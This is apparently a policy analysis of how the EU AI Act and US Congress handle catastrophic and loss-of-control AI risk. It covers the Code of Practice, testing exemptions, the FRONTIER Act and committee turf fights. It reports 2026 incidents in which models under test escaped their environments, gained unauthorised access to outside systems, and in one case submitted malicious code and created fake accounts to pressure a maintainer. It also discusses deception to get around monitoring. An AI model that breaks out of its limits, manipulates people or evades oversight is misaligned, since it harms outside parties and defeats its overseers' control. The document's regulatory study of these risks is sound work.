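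IMCO, the internal market committee, has since begun to treat the subject as part of its remit. In spring 2026 it invited Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos, a model the company had held back because it feared the model could exploit software flaws, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The draft agenda covered the "safety and cybersecurity risks" of advanced systems. King found that committees in Congress often take on new subjects gradually, through individual hearings like this.

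### Which models, and which duties

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can enter the stricter tier under Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Both matter for loss of control, so the Commission could designate a smaller model that acts on its own.

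All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Under Article 55, providers of models in the stricter tier must also evaluate the models, including by deliberately attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

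The definition of systemic risk limits what these provisions cover. Besides affecting the EU market, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That wording fits an accident on the developer's own servers less well than a flaw that reaches thousands of businesses through the products they buy. However, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and according to the recital, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life.

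### What binds by law and what binds through the Code

Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not list them, so companies need further instructions to follow it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, was meant to supply the detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, which Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) describes as voluntary.

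The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It lists possible sources of loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. It also sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Duty | Source | Whom it binds |
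|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Article 55 | Every provider in the stricter tier |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Article 55 | Every provider in the stricter tier |
| Assess loss of control specifically | Code | Signatories |
| Continue development only if the systemic risks are acceptable | Code | Signatories |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning of it | Code | Signatories |

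Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, so Meta has the same legal duties with less guidance on how to meet them.

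The Commission now describes the Code's list as if it applied to all providers of the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when the Commission's enforcement powers began, it said these providers must address loss of control, the other three risks and "threats to fundamental rights". This reading of Article 55 is reasonable in light of the recital, but no court has confirmed it. The Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act but not the Code itself, though breaking a commitment in the Code would serve as evidence of a breach of the Act.

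The history of the Commission's fifth item includes a dispute in March 2025, when several of the Act's negotiators, including Benifei, protested that a draft of the Code made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code still leaves those risks off the list that every signatory must assess, though it requires companies to consider whether they arise. Legislators from an internal market committee and a civil liberties committee had put rights in the law, but a group that included many AI researchers then gave priority to weapons and loss of control. The second step of the venue theory predicts this, since it holds that the people who write the details favour the dangers they know. Companies may also have preferred the shorter list, so expertise is not the only possible reason.

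### The incidents of 2026

Case B, in which an unreleased model escapes a test and breaks into a stranger's computers, closely resembles what happened at two companies. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had left their test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the models were looking for the answers to their own test.

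Nine days later Anthropic reported the results of a review of its own past evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from or through an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. At the end of August another incident came to light, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

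In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of case, in which the model did not have to escape its test environment because the testers had left internet access on. In the July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm.

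European officials learned of the first incident from the company's blog, as Benifei complained at the time. The AI Office had 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 staff. On 2 August the office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, although the duties it enforces had already applied for a year. The Commission may therefore struggle to fine anyone for what happened before that date.

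By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped, had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company that refuses such a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined for that alone.

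On 9 October, the Act's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies" from the two companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

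### The argument that testing is exempt

The legal difficulty is that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Council and the Parliament both wanted a research exemption, and the Parliament's draft made it conditional on respect for fundamental rights and EU law. In the final text, the requirement to comply with EU law is in a separate sentence, so a company that breaks another law during a test does not clearly lose the exemption.

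Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the duty to report because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters calls this gap structural because the most demanding tests, by definition, take place before release. Aviation handles this better, since independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports Küsters's reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

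There are at least four replies, and they are not equally good.

One argument is that a test no longer counts as a test once it reaches a stranger's server. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its controlled environment. This is hard to dispute as policy, but the Act's wording supports it less well. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies with the law, which describes a planned trial. The British test, with its open internet connection, comes closer to the definition than either escape does, but a government body outside the EU ran it.

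The Commission has suggested that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains how this could be so. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's "own use in the Union", and a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is put into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A lab whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased model to write code could therefore have duties for that model.

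However, Pistillo's argument concerns models in use, not models under test. Pistillo thinks the exemption probably covers activity before any internal or external deployment. If the company was already using the same model for its own work, the argument might succeed, but only if some of that use took place in the EU.

Lawyers on the Commission's side could also argue that the model was not new. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If an experimental version shares its pre-training with a product on sale, it is arguably already on the market. This would depend on the facts. The Next Web reported that one of the models in the Hugging Face case was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, whereas MLex describes the models as unreleased. The guidelines are also not binding, and a company could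 say that the definition of a general-purpose model contradicts them.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This seems to be the strongest reply, and it does not depend on the test. Article 55 covers risks from the development of models, and the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model is first placed on the market. A provider that later sells a model is therefore responsible for how it evaluated that model beforehand. If it used a test environment that the model could leave, it may have assessed the risk badly. This argument still fails if the company never releases the model, which some companies may prefer for the models they find most dangerous.

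A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that standard, research on a model that escaped would not qualify, because the conditions were not controlled, although Pistillo presents the comparison only as a starting point. Size is a poor test of whether work is scientific research, since CERN's particle collider is research on an enormous scale.

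*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who upload a model alongside a paper may take on the duties of a commercial provider, because publishing the files can count as placing them on the market. Under the exemptions, a university group with a modest model on a public website may then have more duties than a company whose far more capable model breaks into that website during a test.

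### National security

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The Council widened the exclusion to defence and national security, and the final Act largely kept that wording. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

Under Article 2 of the AI Act as amended in 2026, the exclusion still applies only to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore covers a model on general sale even if an army also buys it. It does not cover a system that a contractor builds only for a defence ministry, however autonomous the system is, or the ministry's own use of it. A military system that nobody could shut down would be a clear case of loss of control, but EU law would not regulate it.

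US officials have often justified reporting duties on AI developers as national defence. The EU cannot use that justification, so its legislators had to present the danger of mass casualties as a risk to the single market, which is why the definition of systemic risk requires an impact on that market. The Commission also has no intelligence service. To judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, the AI Office has to rely on its own staff, outside experts, the model's developer, and whatever information member states choose to share.

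### Narrowed

Catastrophic and loss-of-control risk was unclaimed when the Commission sent its proposal to the Parliament in 2021. It became contested in November 2023, when three large governments resisted binding duties, although that dispute was between the Parliament and governments, not between committees. The final result best fits the description of a *narrowed* risk, because the harm appears in a recital but not in the operative articles, and the legal trigger leaves out some of the worst cases.

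The narrowing came mostly from product law. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the EU's rules with three American laws and bills, and trace the gaps to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that danger comes from outside use, and that duties start at market entry. They also find that regulators learn less about internal models. Under the Code, a provider must send a detailed report on a model when it places it on the market, but for internal models the main document is the provider's general safety framework. Much of the content of the articles on general-purpose models came from governments and the Commission rather than IMCO, but market entry is the trigger IMCO's members would have known best.

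The American comparison suggests that the EU's frame is only partly to blame for the gaps on internal use, since Kwon and Casper find such gaps in all four schemes, including those that mention internal use expressly. Regulators everywhere find it hard to see what happens inside a company. The frame may also narrow the Act less than it seems to, because the Commission is trying to apply the Act to models in testing, and a court may agree that it can.

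If a court does not agree, the law will need changing, as Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped negotiate the Act, has said. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the AI Office can do no more than impose fines and cannot keep a model off the market. This slightly understates its powers, because the Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. But withdrawal is a remedy for products, so it would not affect a model that its developer never put on sale.

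## Catastrophic and loss-of-control risk in Congress

Several bills in Congress, none of which Congress has passed, name loss of control in their binding text and would put duties on developers while a model is still in the laboratory. The EU's AI Act does not clearly do either.

### A testing programme in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who also sponsored the GUARD Act on chatbots, introduced a bill on the most capable AI systems in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, run a testing programme. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers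 that training adjusts). A company that released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill's programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge of the system) and harm to civil liberties or labour markets. The bill sets no threshold of deaths or damage. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, presents the bill as a matter of national security, civil liberties and labour protection.

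The bill also counts loss of control as an adverse incident and defines it in seven alternative ways. One is subverting oversight or shutdown, which is what most people worry about. Another is behaving contrary to instructions, which would include a model that replies in English when its operator asked for French. Such a broad definition does little harm in a programme that only gathers data, but it would be a poor basis for fines.

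A developer has to take part and supply documents, but there is no pass mark, so it could release a system that did badly in every test. The results would go into a report to the developer and a plan for Congress, due within 360 days, on permanent oversight. The department would also have to work out options for dealing with "artificial superintelligence", including nationalisation. Case B, the unreleased model that breaks out of a test and into a stranger's computers, meets several parts of the definition, but no clause requires the developer to report it, so the department would learn of the escape only if it asked for the right documents.

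The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee rather than the committee that oversees the Energy Department. Neither sponsor sits on Commerce, and its chair, Ted Cruz, objects even to voluntary guidance. A year later the bill was still in committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to press for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites. Party leaders can bring a bill to the floor without committee approval, but they rarely do so when the chair opposes it.

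### The FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan began with a much larger text, a discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It ran to 269 pages, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident near the start. Roll Call quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the clause blocking state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best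 federal framework yet proposed for frontier models, but worse than nothing as written because of that clause.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced only the frontier part, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). A press release from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, describes it as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". One would expect sponsors who want few committees involved to cut a bill down like this. The cut worked only partly, because the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee as well as the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

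The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available towards making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

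The bill also lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident", whether or not it causes casualties. Every frontier developer would have to report such incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The list also includes theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it, but the loss-of-control entry has no such exception, so an escape during a test should be reportable. But the bill never defines loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model because it could always have switched it off.

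The bill's other duties depend on a developer's size over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold, besides a model above 10^26 operations | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have it audited every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
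| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

The June draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue. The new test covers a well-funded laboratory that has few customers so far, but not one that sells nothing, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as large. A company that kept its best models to itself and lived on investors' money would have to report incidents but not write a safety framework.

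The computing threshold has a similar problem because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. A developer who learned to build a dangerous model with less computing would fall outside the Act until Congress amended it. The European Commission can designate a smaller model without new legislation.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The suspension power goes further than the EU's power to have a model withdrawn from the market, because it also covers models that nobody sells.

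The standard for everyday safety is less strict. The outside body would check whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels" of mitigation, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. If an assessor thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $10 million, which the benefits of almost any successful product would outweigh. This reasoning works for damage that a society can absorb repeatedly. It is much less convincing for a disaster that could happen only once, and the bill sets no separate limit for such disasters.

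In Case B, the developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about the escape, and its auditor would check whether it had followed its own framework. The Secretary could suspend the model only after finding that it threatened harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and one break-in at one business would not be enough by itself to show that.

The bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". That phrase brings the bill within Congress's constitutional power to legislate, and it closely matches the mandate of the Energy and Commerce Committee. A company might argue that a model it has only tested is not yet in commerce, though this would probably fail because American courts read "commerce" broadly and the bill mentions development and internal use by name. European product law has the same weakness in a more serious form.

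### A vote that the chair did not set

The bill had several early advantages. Its sponsors had spent seven weeks reworking the June draft and had narrowed its preemption clause. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. Trahan, Obernolte and Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, all sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. The timing also helped, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days before the bill was introduced.

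On 16 September the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, declined to say when the committee would vote and said a vote might not come until 2027. "I'm not saying nothing will happen," he said, before pointing to the bill's size (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). The full House passed another bill from his committee that same day, the one on data centres and electricity prices.

This is textbook gatekeeping. The committee never voted the bill down, so no member had to go on record against it, and the chair did not have to argue that the danger was imaginary. A shortage of time does not explain this well, because the chairs had time for other AI bills, though mostly smaller ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, though none of those had reached the House floor. The count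 evidently leaves out the electricity bill.

Guthrie was not the only obstacle. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled three days earlier that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, and President Trump was calling warnings about the technology a hoax. Even if the committee had approved a bill in September, it would not have advanced. Guthrie may have been protecting the committee's jurisdiction or following the leadership, or he may really have thought that a bill of this size needed more time. The public record does not show which.

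On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Congress then had about six weeks left, and any bill it does not pass lapses in early January, so the revision is best understood as preparation for the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers then, and Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, names Frank Pallone as Guthrie's likely successor.

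As Faisal describes it, the revised outline would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. Confirmation would give a Senate committee, probably Commerce, a say in who runs the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the July bill for setting up its enforcer in a single line of the definitions while giving that official at least three sets of regulations to write within 180 days. Under the outline, developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would still face outside evaluations, and the government could issue corrective orders when they left serious risks unaddressed. The July bill let the government restrict a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

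### Committees with rival claims

In late November the *New York Times* reported that bipartisan efforts on AI were gaining momentum, but that slow procedure and turf battles between committees were holding them back. Faisal, who relays the report, adds that committee leaders compete for credit and control, which stalls bills before they can get a hearing. That may be right, but Faisal does not name a bill that one committee held up to keep it from another.

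The bills themselves are better evidence. The House Science Committee's amended version of H.R. 9363 would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the committee oversees. The FRONTIER Act would put its new official in the Commerce Department too, but outside the institute. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on the market for outside assessors, and send the reports to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, not to the House Science Committee.

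The two bills are compatible in principle, since one office could test models while the other enforced the rules. But under House precedent, whichever bill passed first would determine which committee writes frontier AI law for years afterwards, so a committee chair has a reason to prefer no bill this year to another committee's bill.

Other members have offered proposals that are further from becoming law. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. None of the three sits on Energy and Commerce. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have a bill that would require AI companies to build in a human-operated "kill switch". This is the most direct answer to loss of control that any member has proposed, and it is close to the "stop" button in the EU's AI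 Act. However, a switch only helps if someone notices the problem in time. Anthropic found its three cases of unauthorised access only when it reviewed past evaluations, long after anybody could have used a switch.

In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a plan for "catastrophic" risks. She had been doubtful about the timetable since early summer, replying "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The change of majority puts her in line to chair the committee, which makes the plan more important than its timing suggests.

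Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under this draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first, and the developer would have to challenge the order afterwards. This difference matters a great deal if a model has already escaped, because a judge needs evidence and the developer holds most of it at that stage.

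### Older homes for the danger

Congress had legislated on catastrophic risk before any of these bills. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act came from the Senate's homeland security committee and became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. It covers events serious enough to set back human civilisation worldwide, including accidental threats from emerging technologies. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to assess the risk of such events over the next 30 years and to plan for them. The first assessment, published in 2024, included AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids.

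The statute puts no duty on any company. It requires assessments and response plans because the committees that wrote it oversee emergency management and know how to order those.

Two other bills followed in 2024, and both lapsed. The Department of Energy AI Act, summarised in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, would have spent $2.4 billion a year for five years on AI in the national laboratories and required some evaluation of its risks. Most of the act's provisions applied to the government. S. 5616, from the last weeks of that Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, according to the contents list that the U.S. Congress published.

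| Measure | Loss of control | Who must act | Overseer | Committee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Not named; accidents from new technology covered | Government | Homeland Security Department | Senate Homeland Security | Law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | Defined in seven ways | Developers: take part in tests | Energy Department | Senate Commerce | No floor vote |
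| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Part of its focus | Frontier developers | Commerce Department | None: never introduced | Replaced by H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Named, not defined | Developers: report, publish, accept audits | Commerce Department | House Energy and Commerce; Science | No committee vote set |

### The national security route

While Congress waited, the president acted under existing powers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. According to Bullock, the administration then shifted remarkably, from dismissing national security risks to taking them seriously. The president issued an executive order on 2 June.

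The executive order is mostly about defending computers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, describes three efforts to strengthen federal networks, covering national security systems, the military and civilian agencies. All three start within 30 days. The civilian effort also gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to AI-enabled defences. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports a new clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, in which industry participation is voluntary. Developers may also let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Defense One (2026), and the final order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. The Center for Cybersecurity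 Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* notes that the strategies behind the order treat AI as a security capability, an economic asset, an infrastructure issue and a contest with rivals.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. In Lawfare in October, one analyst called the combination of voluntary access and export powers a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one.

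This was the strongest action the US government took against a frontier model all year, and it required no new law. It also bypassed every committee working on a frontier bill. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which oversee export controls, had none of the bills in the table. The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route, because its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited another security reason could presumably still use export controls. Developers would gain written findings, time limits and a right to appeal in court, none of which they can count on now.

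The annual defence bill is also part of the route into law, as it was for the 2022 act on catastrophic risk. In November 2026, a year after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the bill, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged Congress to use it to tighten limits on chip exports. Both sit on the committee that oversees export controls and on the one that writes the defence bill.

Security agencies have intelligence about hostile states, staff with security clearances and laboratories with weapons expertise, which the EU's AI Office lacks. They can also act within days. They, rather than a consumer protection agency, are probably the right institutions to deal with a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen or a foreign government looking for flaws in the power grid.

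The route covers a developer's own accidents poorly. Each of its tools is designed to stop an outsider with bad intentions, such as a thief stealing the model, a rival buying the chips or a hacker attacking a hospital. Case B involves no such person. The executive order might help the business defend itself, particularly if it is a bank or a utility, but it does not require the developer to contain its model, report the escape or warn anyone. Export controls would not ordinarily apply to a test inside the United States.

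Voluntary review also gives the public very little information. Neither the company nor the government has to disclose what officials learn, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require published frameworks and redacted audit reports.

The national security frame does not always favour safety rules. McDaniel quotes Speaker Johnson telling the laboratories to slow themselves down if they want to, and warning that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". None of the bills described here would impose a full moratorium, but members can use Johnson's argument against smaller duties as well.

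### Contested, and narrowed by the executive

Members of Congress have been working on catastrophic and loss-of-control risk since at least 2022. They have defined it, drafted duties and penalties, and asked congressional leaders for votes. The FRONTIER Act treats loss of control more directly than the EU's AI Act, which mentions it only in a recital.

Catastrophic and loss-of-control risk comes closest to being *contested* in Congress. Two House committees have rival texts on who should oversee frontier models, a Senate bill names a third overseer, and all of them have stalled. But the only identifiable step is one chair's decision not to schedule a vote, which would have stopped the FRONTIER Act even if no other committee had wanted jurisdiction. The jurisdiction dispute may have made that decision easier, or it may be a respectable explanation for stopping a bill that the leadership did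 not want anyway. The next Congress offers a partial test. If the same bill stalls under a chair who favours it, while the Science Committee still presses its own version, the jurisdiction explanation will look much stronger.

The range of AI risks being addressed has narrowed in the executive branch. Officials took up weapons, cyberattacks and foreign rivals because they already had powers over those, and left the containment of AI systems to the companies.

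## Special committees, state legislatures and preemption

If no standing committee will move a bill on AI, its supporters can ask party leaders for a new committee or turn to a state legislature. Companies that dislike the resulting state laws then have a reason to ask Congress to preempt them.

### Bodies that could only advise

The European Parliament set up a temporary committee on AI in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Special committees cannot amend legislation. They hold hearings and write a report, which the full Parliament may adopt as a non-binding resolution. Even so, the political groups argued over what the committee should cover. According to Petitjean and Fontana's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, the social democrats wanted it to cover only AI, while the liberals, who were going to chair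 it, wanted it to cover all digital affairs. Members were already working on many reports about digital policy. The committee's final name, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), accommodated both groups.

AIDA finished its work in spring 2022, and the Parliament adopted the committee's report that May by 495 votes to 34. The report was mainly about Europe falling behind the United States and China, with chapters on health, climate, jobs, democracy and security. It warned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but loss of control over advanced general-purpose models was not one of its main subjects.

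The report did not lead to a law of its own and came too late to shape the first draft of the Parliament's position on the AI Act, which the rapporteurs had published two weeks earlier. AIDA's influence came mostly through its members. Its chair, Dragoș Tudorache, became the civil liberties committee's rapporteur on the AI Act, and its rapporteur, Axel Voss, wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion.

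In 2023, the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues organised their own discussions outside the committees. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) counts nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. One was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios". The forums could not issue subpoenas or vote on anything, and afterwards the work went back to the standing committees. *Senate committees take lead after Schumer wraps up AI forums* (Communications Daily, January 2024) reported that senators were mainly interested in election disinformation, deepfakes and watermarks. It was an election year, which probably explains this focus better than the committees' mandates do.

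The Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap in May 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research, though Jalonick (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, gave that figure as a three-year total. On catastrophic risk, the group asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. It also hoped that committees would "continue to seek outside input". The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) pointed out that the roadmap was not proposed legislation and could become obsolete if the majority changed, as it did when Republicans won the Senate that November.

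The House set up a bipartisan task force in February 2024 under Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. According to FedScoop, it was to write a report "in consultation with committees of jurisdiction". Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists the task force's principles, which include keeping regulation divided by sector and proceeding incrementally. The principle closest to catastrophic risk is a general one about protecting people from AI's risks. Regulating by sector also suits the existing committees, since each can keep handling AI in its own field.

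Neither American report led directly to a statute. Schumer said he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of 2024, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, did get through a standing committee. It would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, resisted. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors brought it back in February 2026.

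Like AIDA, the task force may have had a lasting effect on its leaders. Obernolte later wrote the June 2026 draft with Lori Trahan, and Lieu sponsored the "kill switch" bill.

### Proposals for an AI committee in 2027

Select committees are temporary or special-purpose committees that a chamber creates by resolution. Most can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. In September 2026 the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Senate's leaders asking them to create one on AI at the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, presents the letter as a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the industry was rushing to build AI systems that can improve themselves. The committee would have bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend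 legislation. It would cover national security, jobs, children, elections and energy, among other subjects, and would overlap with nearly all of the standing committees' existing work on AI.

*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar call later that month by Ben Ray Luján, another Democrat. Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee that "could complement the work of our other relevant committees" in a 19 November letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Democratic leader. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without people directing the work.

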